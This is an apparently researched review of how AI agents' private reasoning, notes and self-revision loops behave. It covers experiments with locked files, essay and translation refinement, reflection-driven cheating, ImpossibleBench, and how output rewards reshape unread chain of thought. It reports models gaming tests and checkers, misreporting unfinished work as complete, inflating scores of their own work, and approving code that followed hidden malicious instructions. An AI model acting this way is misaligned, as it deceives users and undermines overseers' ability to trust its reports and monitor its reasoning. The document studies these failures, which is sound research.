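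To make the training examples, Kontonis and colleagues had a GPT-5 model write the summaries and then, in a separate step, score them out of ten, mainly on whether they preserved formulas, values and methods. Only 28% of first drafts scored at least eight, but 92% did after feedback and revision. A self-revision loop therefore shaped the text used to teach models how to record their reasoning. The scoring favoured complete summaries rather than reassuring ones, but it still put optimization pressure on text in the reasoning channel.

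The experiment also showed that hidden text can keep influencing a model. The model wrote each summary while it could still see the full block, and the software kept the model's internal calculations for the summary's words. When the researchers recalculated these from the summary alone, accuracy on an earlier competition fell by 15 points. The summaries therefore weren't a complete record of what the model was using. SelfCompact restarts the model from text, so hidden text can't influence it in this way.

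### Why deletion makes notes useful

Suppose an agent works out in private that its calendar function fails when two bookings meet at midnight, and the software deletes that reasoning before the next turn. The agent must then work it out again unless it recorded the finding in text that survives, such as a reply, a file or a code comment. Even a one-line note saves a good deal of repeated work. Reflexion stores reflections for this purpose, but a model could also learn to leave notes without being told to. If agents that leave themselves good notes succeed more often at long tasks, training on the results will favour writing such notes, even when no grader reads them.

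Some products encourage agents to save notes to files. Anthropic lets customers clear old tool results once the input passes a set length (100,000 tokens by default), while keeping the latest three. If the agent also has a memory tool, it gets an automatic warning before the clearing starts so that it can save what it needs.

An agent's notes can also be read by both the agent and a person. Several recent Claude models write short progress updates between tool calls, covering what they have just found and what they will do next. Anthropic describes these as written for the person watching the agent, and distinguishes them from reasoning. The person sees a summary of the update, while the model gets the full version back on its next step. On Sonnet 5.5, customers can turn off the thinking that comes before a response, and the model still writes these updates. Some of its reasoning may well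 move into them then, though Anthropic's guide includes no test of this.

### An experiment with locked files

Mouseli and Moayedi tested how much an agent relies on fresh reasoning versus text it wrote earlier. They built a small file system with three log files and a report, each either locked or unlocked. The agent had to move every unlocked log file to an archive, leave locked files alone, and make sure the report was locked at the end.

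The first message listed the state of every lock. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program switched the lock on a random file and reported which file it was, but not whether it was now locked. If alpha.log started unlocked and the program had switched it once, the agent had to work out that it was now locked. The record of events and commands stayed in the agent's input, so the agent always had enough information to work out the current state.

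The researchers used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, both of which can run with reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, they tried three retention rules:

- **Commands only.** The software deleted all earlier reasoning and replies.
- **Replies.** The software deleted the reasoning but kept the visible replies, which is the default for these models.
- **Everything.** The software kept both.

With reasoning off, the model wrote only commands, so there was nothing else to keep. The main measure was the violation rate:

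violation rate = attempts to move or delete a locked file ÷ all attempts to move or delete a file

counting only files that were still in the logs folder.

In tasks of up to eight turns, Qwen3-8B had a violation rate of 22.8% without reasoning and between 1.4% and 2.3% with it, depending on which earlier text was kept. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rates were 15.2% and between 3.4% and 4.8%. Almost all of the improvement came from new reasoning before each command. When only the commands were kept from earlier turns, this new reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping all the earlier reasoning and replies as well lowered it by another 0.5 points, which could have been chance.

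What the software kept from earlier turns mattered more in longer tasks. Over sixteen turns and seven lock changes, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning. With fresh reasoning, the rate was 4.6% when the software kept only commands, 4.8% when it kept replies, and 1.7% when it kept everything, including the private reasoning. At least for this model, the private reasoning contained something useful that the visible replies lacked.

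### What the visible replies carried

These models had a separate place to think, but they often put reasoning in their replies too. In the runs where the software kept everything, 72% of Qwen3-8B's replies and 83% of Qwen3.5-9B's contained a short reasoning note.

To find out whether the notes were useful, Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 decisions per model from those runs and replayed them with different parts of the earlier text removed. The table shows how many of each model's 400 decisions broke a lock rule.

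| Model | Fresh reasoning? | Commands only | Replies kept | Everything kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 21 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | 39 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

When a model couldn't reason afresh, seeing its earlier replies prevented most violations, and adding its earlier private reasoning made almost no difference. The visible replies thus served the purpose one would expect private reasoning to serve. But part of the improvement came from caution. With its full history but no new reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B safely moved only 24 log files, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh and saw only its earlier commands.

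### When a note goes out of date

A note describes the situation when it was written. Mouseli and Moayedi looked for points where the agent had correctly noted the state of a lock and nothing had changed since. They compared the agent's next command with and without an announcement that the lock had just switched. For each model, they tested 75 switches that locked the file and 75 that unlocked it.

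Without fresh reasoning, the agents mostly ignored the announcement, and notes that had helped while they were accurate now caused mistakes. When Qwen3-8B had noted that a file was unlocked and the file then became locked, it still moved the file in 31 of the 75 cases, compared with only 10 when its notes were deleted.

Fresh reasoning made the agents respond to the change, though not reliably. The researchers scored the response from −1 to 1, where 0 meant the announcement had no net effect on whether the agent moved the file. With replies kept, fresh reasoning raised the score from 0.07 to 0.33 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.11 to 0.31 for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, that file's lock had also switched earlier in the task, and the model's reasoning ended in the false conclusion that the file was unlocked.

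The model seemed to be confusing separate announcements. When the researchers numbered them and explained that each was a new event, the unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 in a rerun. The notes were probably not the main cause of the remaining errors, because Qwen3-8B responded better to the change with both notes and fresh reasoning than with fresh reasoning alone.

### Swapping the reasoning

Mouseli and Moayedi tested whether fresh reasoning helps only because it gives the model more tokens before it acts. They replayed 400 saved prompts per model with different text in the thinking block. Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 49% with no reasoning and 6% with its own. A string of dots as long as the real reasoning made almost no difference, and neither did the model's reasoning from another run of the same task in which the files were in a different state. An accurate table of every file's lock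 and location, placed just before the command, lowered the rate only to 32%. The model often moved a file that the table listed as locked, so accurate information alone wasn't enough to make it act safely.

The researchers then gave the model reasoning that contradicted the facts. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started locked or unlocked, had the model reason about each, and swapped the reasoning. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when given the reasoning it wrote for the locked version. When given the reasoning for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, compared with 45 when the file was unlocked. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the swap, and also in 41 when the file was unlocked. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the agent's action in at most two pairs.

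Changing only the sentences about the lock altered the agent's move in just one pair. The action seemed to depend on the plan and conclusions in the reasoning rather than on any single stated fact.

The result was less consistent when the lock had switched once since the start. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it had its own reasoning. The swap had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the locked file in 12 of 303 pairs with the swapped reasoning and 7 with its own.

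In the short tasks, deleting the fresh reasoning hurt the agents, while deleting their visible notes mattered little. This counts against a strong claim that self-revision erases the boundary between private reasoning and public output, because the opposite should have happened if the notes had replaced private reasoning. Swapping the fresh reasoning also often changed the action, so that reasoning was more than a commentary on a decision the model had already made. A monitor reading it would be reading one of the causes of the behaviour, although Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test monitoring.

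The experiment also favoured fresh reasoning by keeping the full record of events in the input, so an agent could always rebuild the current state without its notes. After compaction, an agent may have only its summary, and Mouseli and Moayedi acknowledge that retained reasoning could matter more then. Both models were small and came from one developer. The study also didn't reward them for how their notes read, so it can't show what happens when a model reasons afresh from notes that training has taught it to make reassuring.

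### Thinking budgets and extra turns

A result from the research group Epoch AI suggests that agents may be able to make up for limited private reasoning by taking more turns. Epoch tested Claude Opus 4.5 with different thinking budgets, which limit the tokens a model can spend on private reasoning. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the model scored the same at every budget, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did better at higher reasoning settings. The budget did affect Opus 4.5's score on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style problems. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists both tests as internal evaluations.

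Epoch suggested that the format might explain the difference. It runs FrontierMath as an agentic loop, in which the model can take many turns, and OTIS Mock AIME as a single question. Opus 4.5 may have used the extra turns to compensate for a small thinking budget.

The explanation is plausible but untested. The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and the scores don't show whether the extra work took place in visible messages, in code, or in many short stretches of private thought. Running the same problems in both formats would isolate the effect of the format, and reading the transcripts would show where the model reasoned. If Epoch is right, a limit on private reasoning doesn't limit an agent's total reasoning, and some of it may move into text that graders can read.

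Newer models may behave differently. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* ranks it 61st of 240 models. The test would also be hard to repeat on current Claude models, which don't accept a fixed thinking budget. Customers instead choose an effort level, which Anthropic says affects the whole response, including the visible text.

### The text that one coding agent writes

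Suppose a coding agent has to write the calendar function, test it and save it to a shared project. The table lists seven kinds of text it might produce. Vendors rarely publish exactly what their graders read during training, so the third column is a judgement about what is plausible. The fourth assumes a setup like that of recent Claude models, which keep earlier reasoning by default.

| Text | Who reads it | Might a grader score it? | Does it return to the model's input? |
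|---|---|---|---|
| **Thinking block:** private reasoning about the midnight bug | The model, and the vendor's monitors if it runs any. The customer gets at most a summary. | Not under a policy of leaving reasoning ungraded, but accidents happen. | Yes, until compaction, clearing or a change of model removes it. |
| **Progress message:** "Found the midnight bug, fixing it now" | The user watching the agent | Yes, if the grader reads the whole transcript or judges communication. A grader that only runs tests would ignore it. | Yes, in full, even if the user saw only a summary. |
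| **Tool-call argument:** the new code, or a command to run the tests | The software that runs the tool, and sometimes a user who has to approve it | Yes, at least through its effects, because the code determines whether the tests pass. | Usually, though the software may clear old calls. |
| **Notes file:** a list of bugs found and fixes tried | The model, and anyone who opens the file | Possibly, if the file is in the project that the grader inspects | Only when the agent opens it again, which may be after compaction. |
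| **Commit message:** a short description saved with the code change | Other programmers | Yes, if the grader reviews the change as a colleague would | Yes, as part of the command that saved it, and again if the agent reads the project's history. |
| **Summary:** the agent's account of its work, written for compaction | The model. The customer can read it with some vendors but not with others. | Possibly, if the vendor trains models to summarise well. Otherwise only through the success of later work. | Yes, in place of the history it summarises. |
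| **Final answer:** a report to the user that the function works | The user | Almost certainly | Yes, if the user sends another message. |

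## Can revision favour the judge over the task without any training?

An agent that rereads its own messages, notes and reviews can drift away from its task even if nobody updates its weights. Suppose a model repeatedly revises the calendar function and also acts as judge, scoring each version out of ten and commenting on it. The first version gets six and a request for more explanation in the code. The model adds some and gets eight. Its input now includes the request and the higher score, so the next version will probably contain still more explanation, whether or not the function can merge two bookings that meet at midnight. After five rounds, the score may have reached nine even though the function still can't merge those bookings.

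Revision can raise a judge's score without improving real quality, within one run and with no change to the model's weights. This is called in-context reward hacking. It can happen without any intention to deceive, since the judge may overlook something or a draft may get a lucky score.

### How a loop optimises with fixed weights

A loop can raise its score by using feedback to change what the model writes next (steering) or by having the software keep the drafts that score well (selection), and many loops do both.

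*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) gives a simple mathematical model of steering. Each time a reflection marks a reasoning step as wrong, the step's likelihood relative to the alternatives is multiplied by e^(−η), where η measures how strongly the model responds to feedback. After k marks, the factor is e^(−kη). If η is 0.7, one mark roughly halves the step's relative likelihood, and three marks cut it to about an eighth. Real models won't follow the formula exactly, but it shows how the effect of repeated marks compounds, and that a mistaken mark would suppress a good step as strongly as a correct mark suppresses a bad one.

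For selection, write the judge's score as S = Q + E, where Q is the draft's real quality and E is the judge's error. Choosing the draft with the highest S favours high quality, but it also favours errors in the draft's favour. If Q and E vary independently and follow normal distributions, the real share of any gain in score is on average

σ_Q² ÷ (σ_Q² + σ_E²)

where σ_Q² and σ_E² are the variances of quality and error. When the judge's errors vary as much as the drafts' quality, only half of the apparent progress is real.

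A revision can score better purely by luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep any version that scored better on a small test. The final test score was higher than accuracy on questions outside the test, by 13 to 20 points when the test had 16 items and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

Real quality can also fall. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies four possible patterns as selection by an imperfect score gets stronger: quality can keep rising, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then recover. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows a rise and then a fall in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. The usual explanation is that a large enough batch will include answers unlike anything in the reward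 model's training data, and the reward model overrates some of them. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in robot control, where increasing N led more often to actions with over-optimistic scores.

Steering and selection can reinforce each other. If the software keeps only high-scoring drafts in the model's input, drafts that exploit a flaw in the scoring stay there, and the model writes more like them. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes this as a risk of its own method but does not measure it.

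### The essay experiment

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested whether feedback alone could make a judge's score diverge from human opinion. The experiment started with 23 personal essays from college applications, collected in 2019, when applicants were unlikely to have had help from a language model. As in Self-Refine, one model both judged and rewrote the text, with a different prompt for each role. As judge, it scored the current essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details, style and overall quality, and wrote comments and suggestions. As author, it used this feedback to write the next version. The loop ran for five rounds.

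The loop accepted every rewrite, so any drift came from steering rather than selection. The author and the judge each saw either one or three previous rounds, which made four settings. Each setting used 23 essays, giving 92 trajectories for GPT-3.5 and 92 for GPT-4. Each trajectory contained six versions of an essay, including the original.

The researchers hired 23 human raters, all native English speakers with a background in the humanities, who used the same scoring guide as the model. Three raters graded each essay. No rater saw more than one essay from the same trajectory, so nobody could give a version credit for improving on the previous one. As a further control, an "offline" judge with the same model and prompt as the judge in the loop scored each essay separately, without the history. Its scores never reached the author.

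With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewrites much higher than the humans did. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the humans', which suggests that the revision process caused the gap, rather than the use of a model as judge. Conventions was the only criterion on which both the humans and the judge found that the essays kept improving. On the other criteria, human scores levelled off after one rewrite or fell in later rounds.

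GPT-4 also gave its own rewrites higher scores than the humans did, but the effect was weaker. The human scores lagged in the middle rounds and then rose, so the two sets of scores didn't move in opposite directions. Pan and colleagues suggested that stronger models might be less susceptible, but they compared only two models.

These results cast some doubt on Self-Refine's biggest gains, at least where GPT-4 rather than a person chose the preferred version.

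### Shared history and shared errors

The gap for GPT-3.5 depended on whether the author and judge saw the same history.

| Rounds the author saw | Rounds the judge saw | Gap between judge and humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

Extra history made the gap worse only when both roles had it, so the amount of history can't explain this pattern. Showing three rounds to only one role put more text into the loop than showing one round to both, yet the gap was no longer significant.

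Pan and colleagues proposed that the author and judge made the same mistakes because they were the same model. When the author mistakes a change for an improvement, the judge does too. As the dialogue grows, the opening instructions that distinguish the two roles make up a smaller part of the input, and both roles then converge on an essay that they overrate.

The simplest version of this hypothesis doesn't easily explain the offline judge's scores. The offline judge was the same model, so it should have had the same blind spots, yet it mostly agreed with the human raters. Shared weights therefore weren't enough to produce the gap without the shared history. The judge in the loop may have raised its scores because it could see that the author had followed its advice, but it saw at least one earlier round in all four settings, so this effect should have inflated scores in all of them.

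The evidence for the role of shared history is limited. Each setting had only 23 trajectories and the ratings were subjective, so a gap may be real even if it wasn't statistically significant. The experiment also never paired an author with a different model as judge, which would have been the most direct test of whether shared errors matter.

Later work supports the idea that a model tends to repeat its own errors when it checks its work. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models find mistakes in reasoning about audio, reports that most of the stronger critics were worse at finding mistakes in their own reasoning than in other models' reasoning. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, links models' preference for their own text to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. A model's own writing has low perplexity for that model, and judges tend to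 give higher scores to text that has low perplexity for them. The survey warns that an agent revising a scientific paper against a judge from the same model family may improve only what the judge responds to.

### Side effects and self-bias

A revision loop can also cause harm that its judge isn't assessing. In a study that Pan and colleagues summarise, Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) had a model repeatedly revise tweets to get more engagement from simulated users, and the tweets also became more toxic. The essay experiment found a narrower problem, in which the judge scored essays wrongly on the criteria it had been told to apply.

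Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how the error grows over many rounds. They defined self-bias as

bias = average of (model's score for its own output − true score)

and tested six models on translation, writing with a list of required concepts, and mathematics. The model saw only the latest draft and feedback. The software accepted a revision only if the model gave it a higher score than the previous draft, so the loop combined steering with selection.

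Self-bias grew over ten rounds on all three tasks. To check the result against human judgment, a graduate student graded sample translations from Yoruba into English on a 25-point scale. The table shows how many more points the models gave their own translations than the student did.

| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

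The exact sizes are uncertain because there were only one rater and 50 examples. The translations also showed no real improvement on an automatic measure that compared them with correct ones.

One of GPT-4's translations shows how this happens. The original sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic, but GPT-4 wrote that four rats had developed diabetes. Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Presently" and "added" to "elaborated" but left the main error in place. The human score stayed at −11, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to 0, the mark for a perfect translation. Across the sample, automatic measures of fluency and understandability rose, but accuracy didn't.

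Selection could increase the bias without any revision. LLaMA2-7B's bias was 8.8 points when it scored a single translation, and 20.9 when it wrote 32 translations and picked the one it scored highest.

Xu and colleagues found that the self-bias of the largest LLaMA2 model stopped growing after about five rounds, while that of the smaller versions kept increasing. They also found that feedback from an outside evaluator reduced the bias and improved the translations. That evaluator could see a correct translation, which made it a much better judge than the ones most loops use.

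### Reflection over repeated attempts

In the essay and translation loops, the model was trying to do the task. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) asked whether reflection could lead a model to cheat, using artificial tasks in which honest work couldn't earn a high reward. As in Reflexion, the model reflected after each failure and tried again, but here its earlier attempts, rewards and reflections all stayed in its input.

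On the main task, the model could succeed only by misrepresenting unfinished work as complete. GPT-4o mini never did so in over 10,000 separate attempts, but with reflection it did so in 2% of 512 runs. Extra tries alone are unlikely to explain this difference, given how many separate attempts had failed. For GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview, the rate rose from about 1% or less in single attempts to as much as 97% with reflection. On the most extreme task, which required the model to interfere with the calculation of its own reward, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o mini succeeded while its weights were fixed.

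These rates show that a model can look safe on a single attempt but behave very differently after a few rounds of feedback. They don't measure how often ordinary revision leads to cheating, because the prompts told the model to seek a higher reward and the tasks offered no honest way to get one.

The more capable models cheated more often and after fewer reflections. This seems to contradict the essay and translation results, where stronger models had less trouble, but a difference in the judge may explain it. In the essay loop, a stronger model improved the judge as well as the author. In the cheating tasks, the scoring rule stayed the same, so a stronger model was only better at finding the rule's weakness.

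### Newer models and newer loops

None of the later studies described here repeats the essay experiment with current models and human raters. They cover related problems, often in programming, where tests replace the judge.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions, so a program could pass the tests only by cheating. On the harder set of tasks, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, so most of the cheating didn't depend on repeated submissions or feedback. It also raised the success rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. Letting models stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

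Faulty feedback can also turn correct work into incorrect work. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected answers of two example tests in each of 184 programming problems, so no correct program could pass either test. After each attempt, the model saw one failed test and revised its program. Accuracy on the hidden tests, which were correct, fell over the turns for all six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 often followed a false test and then reversed the change when it saw a correct one. Claude's accuracy kept falling, although it had improved from turn to turn when the example tests were correct.

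For most of the models, the most common failure was to conclude that they had misread the problem and write a program for a different one. Whether this counts as reward hacking is debatable, since most of the tests were correct and a careful programmer would also take a failed test seriously. But the loop still replaced good programs with worse ones that fitted the feedback better. Reinforcement learning increased the number of these errors in two small models, and adding faulty tests to the training reduced it.

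Agents can now carry feedback from one task to the next. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) surveys systems that revise their own instructions, memory and control software while the model's weights stay fixed. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested seven models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each prompt included a record of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose an action that had earned good feedback before but was bad for the user or the business. Without the record, the rate was zero. In one case, a medical agent offered reassurance and breathing advice to someone who had been shot. The researchers wrote the records, so the experiment measures how easily such records can mislead an agent rather than how often they do. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest,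 so general capability doesn't predict the result well.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports a failure in a working system where one model rated code quality from 1 to 5 and another rewrote the first model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a reference set. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a meaningless placeholder. The rating model then stopped producing scores that the software could read, so the software recorded every score as 3. This brought the average error against the reference ratings down from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system adopted the rewrite.

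In Wahi's system, the model that proposes changes retries within one conversation, so it accumulates the grader's objections. Wahi acknowledges that the model can end up satisfying the grader rather than improving the task, which is close to the concern about shared history in the essay experiment. The system therefore also applies mechanical checks that the grader's approval can't override.

Revision can exploit gaps in mechanical checks too. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for mathematical constructions by having a language model repeatedly change programs and keeping the best ones. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes that it does this without training the model on the target problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that the system sometimes exploited loopholes in the program that checked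 its results instead of solving the problem.

Revision can also repair flawed instructions. In *Specification Self-Correction* (2025), models exploited flaws in their written instructions in 50–70% of initial attempts. Each model was then asked to critique its response and rewrite the instructions, which typically reduced this vulnerability by more than 90%. This suggests that a model can expose a loophole with the same skill it uses to exploit one. But letting a model rewrite its own instructions is risky, as Wahi's deleted scoring guide shows.

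### Judging an action just taken

The closest recent counterpart to the essay experiment's offline judge is in Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues' *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). They asked ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, to rate the correctness or risk of code and other actions. In the baseline, the action appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, the model rated the action in the same response that produced it, or in a later turn of the same conversation.

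Models tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files. The bias was stronger for bad work than for good work, so the ratings became worse at distinguishing the two. For code correctness, the researchers measured how reliably the ratings put a working program above a broken one, where 1 means always and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.99 when models rated the code in a new conversation, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same response.

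Telling the model that it had written the code barely changed its rating. The bias came from the position of the code in the conversation, and was strongest when the model had written the code itself. A judge can therefore do well on a fixed set of examples from other sources and then perform worse on its own work. The problem is fairly easy to avoid by having the model judge the action in a new conversation. Khullar and colleagues didn't test agents that work over many turns, or what happens after compaction.

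A new conversation doesn't remove a model's preference for its own style. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) had eleven models that handle images and text grade one another's conversations. After adjusting for the quality of each model and the strictness of each judge, all eleven gave themselves extra points, 2.6 on average and 12.9 for the weakest model. The effect may extend to related models. In *K-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol ranked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, second of nine, while the other two judges ranked it fourth. This may reflect a preference for a familiar style or a real difference in how Sol judged quality.

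### Does the drift reach private reasoning?

None of these experiments shows that in-context reward hacking changes what a model writes in private. The GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in the essay and translation studies had no separate scratchpad. The programming and memory studies measured programs, actions and scores.

McKee-Reid and colleagues came closest to reading private reasoning. They gave the models a space for thinking and told them that neither the user nor the reward process could see it. They report that GPT-4o mini's reasoning there became more openly deceptive after they trained the model on successful attempts, so the effect of rereading feedback can't be separated from the effect of the new weights. They describe the change only through selected examples, and note that the reasoning was often less coherently deceptive than in those examples.

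Khullar and colleagues varied how much private reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated its own harmful code. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias. They measured the rating, not the content of the reasoning, so the model might have recognised the danger in private and still reported a low risk, or missed the danger altogether. A monitor reading the reasoning would have useful evidence only in the first case.

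Researchers could test this directly by repeating the essay experiment with a reasoning model whose raw chain of thought they can read. They would keep the weights fixed and measure real quality with human raters, or with hidden tests for code. At each round, a separate reader would see only the private reasoning and predict whether the new draft was better than the last. If those predictions became less accurate as the judge's scores drifted from real quality, the drift would have reached the reasoning.

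Such a test would need several controls. The model should also assess each draft in a new conversation, to show what it can recognise without the history. In some runs, the researchers should substitute equally long feedback from an independent judge, because a long input, regardless of its content, might make the reasoning less informative. In others, they should delete the private reasoning between rounds to test whether the visible critiques alone can cause the change. They could also replace a flattering critique with an accurate one in a single round, keep everything else the same, and compare the private reasoning that follows.

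If the model wrote in its private reasoning that a draft was worse but would please the judge, the revision loop would have changed its output while its reasoning stayed candid. But the model might instead repeat the judge's praise in private, then find the fault when shown the same draft in a new conversation. In that case, the text visible in the first conversation would have shaped its reasoning without any training.

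## How can a reward on the output change reasoning that no grader reads?

The essay and translation loops drifted while the models' weights stayed fixed. Training changes the weights, so its effects outlast any one conversation. Even if a developer follows the policy of ungraded reasoning and gives the grader only the output, the reward can change what the model writes in its scratchpad because of how training turns rewards into weight changes.

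### Two terms in one update

Given a task x, the model writes private reasoning r and then an output y. The probability of the pair is π(r | x) × π(y | x, r), where π stands for the model with its current weights θ. The grader reads only y and returns a reward R(y). Training tries to raise the average reward

J(θ) = Σ π(r | x) π(y | x, r) R(y)

where the sum runs over every possible pair of reasoning and output. The gradient, written ∇, lists how much J would change if each weight changed slightly. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, and the log of a product is a sum of logs, the gradient splits into two terms:

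∇J = E[R(y) ∇log π(r | x)] + E[R(y) ∇log π(y | x, r)]

E means the average over the responses the model samples. The reasoning term, on the left, changes how likely the model is to write r. The output term, on the right, changes how likely it is to write y after r. The same reward multiplies both terms. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same split for training in which a checker reads only the final answer.

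A widely used version of this rule, called GRPO, samples a group of responses and gives each one a score of

(reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

In the earlier programming example, three of eight attempts passed the unit tests. If a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0, the average reward is 0.375. Every token in a passing attempt then scores about +1.3, and every token in a failing one about −0.8.

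The reasoning term directly affects the scratchpad. Let Q(r) be the average reward of the outputs that follow reasoning r. Averaging over those outputs turns the reasoning term into E[Q(r) ∇log π(r | x)]. Subtracting the overall average reward from Q(r) leaves this expectation unchanged, so training makes reasoning more likely if the outputs after it tend to score above average, and less likely if they tend to score below. This happens even if the grader never sees r, as long as some kinds of reasoning lead to better-scoring outputs than others.

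The output term can affect the scratchpad too, because both terms update the same weights. Write g for the output term. A small step of size η in the direction of g changes the log-probability of any piece of reasoning by approximately

η × g · ∇log π(r | x)

The dot product measures how closely two directions align. If it is positive, learning to write better-scoring outputs also makes that reasoning more likely, and if it is negative, the same learning makes the reasoning less likely. When the same weights produce both texts, the product would be exactly zero only by coincidence. It could still be very small, and the formula can't show how large it is in a real model.

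The programmer Brendan Long (2025) argued in *Can Reasoning Models Avoid the Most Forbidden Technique?* that training a model's normal outputs automatically applies "the same optimization pressure" to its reasoning. He predicted that a model penalised for writing the number 5 in its answers would come to avoid fives in its scratchpad, even where it needed them for arithmetic. "The same" is too strong, since the dot product can be small or even negative, but the prediction illustrates how training on outputs could change reasoning.

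Long's original evidence was weaker than the argument. When asked, Claude would think in Spanish, or think about cute animals instead of doing a sum it was given, which seemed odd if nothing had trained its reasoning to obey users. In a later update to the post, Long suspected that the cause was mostly accidental training on the reasoning itself. An outsider who sees only the finished model can't easily tell whether its reasoning was shaped indirectly by rewards on the output or directly by a grader that read the scratchpad by mistake.

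A developer could try to protect the scratchpad by leaving its tokens out of the update. This would remove the reasoning term, and with it the main way that training improves reasoning, but the output term would still change the weights that also produce the reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, quotes a short parable by the researcher known as Davidad in which Frog puts the chain of thought in a box that gradients can't enter, and Toad replies that "there is still selection pressure."

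Some of that selection comes from developers, who may use a monitor to find training tasks that the model can cheat on and then repair those tasks. The cheats that remain are the ones the monitor missed, so later training may favour them. In a passage that Zvi quotes, OpenAI described this as a very slight evolutionary pressure on the chain of thought and said it had found no evidence of it in practice.

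### Doubtful and confident reasoning

To see the effect of the reasoning term, suppose the model reasons in one of two ways, with equal probability, before it writes the calendar function. In doubtful reasoning, it notes that it isn't sure how the code should treat bookings that meet at midnight. In confident reasoning, it expresses no such doubt. The grader gives a reward of 1 to 40% of the outputs that follow doubtful reasoning and to 80% of those that follow confident reasoning. It gives the rest 0.

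Let p be the probability of doubtful reasoning. The model sets it through a number z, called a logit, with p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), so z = 0 gives 50%. The average reward is

J = 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p)

and its gradient with respect to z is

p(1 − p) × (0.4 − 0.8) = 0.25 × (−0.4) = −0.1

One step of size 1 moves z from 0 to −0.1, which cuts the probability of doubtful reasoning from 50% to about 47.5%. If the acceptance rates stay the same, about 33 such steps reduce that probability to 10%. The average reward rises from 0.6 to 0.76 over those steps, so the run looks successful to the developer.

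The figure of −0.1 is also the covariance between the reward and a variable that equals 1 for doubtful reasoning and 0 for confident reasoning. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) generalize this connection to describe how any trait of a model's responses changes during reinforcement learning, and arrive at the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation sets the change in a trait's average equal to the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, which reward replaces in training. A trait that the reward never targeted can therefore spread or fade because it tends to occur alongside something that earns reward. When Soubki and colleagues trained language models with GRPO, the equation's estimates closely matched the changes they measured. The equation applies whether or not the trait appears in the part of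 the response that the grader reads.

The doubtful reasoning in the example may disappear through ordinary learning. Perhaps the model expressed doubt because it hadn't learned the right rule for midnight, and its code was often wrong for the same reason. As training teaches it the rule, the doubts should disappear without making the model any harder to monitor. Most changes that reinforcement learning makes to a chain of thought are presumably of this kind, and they are the reason for training reasoning models.

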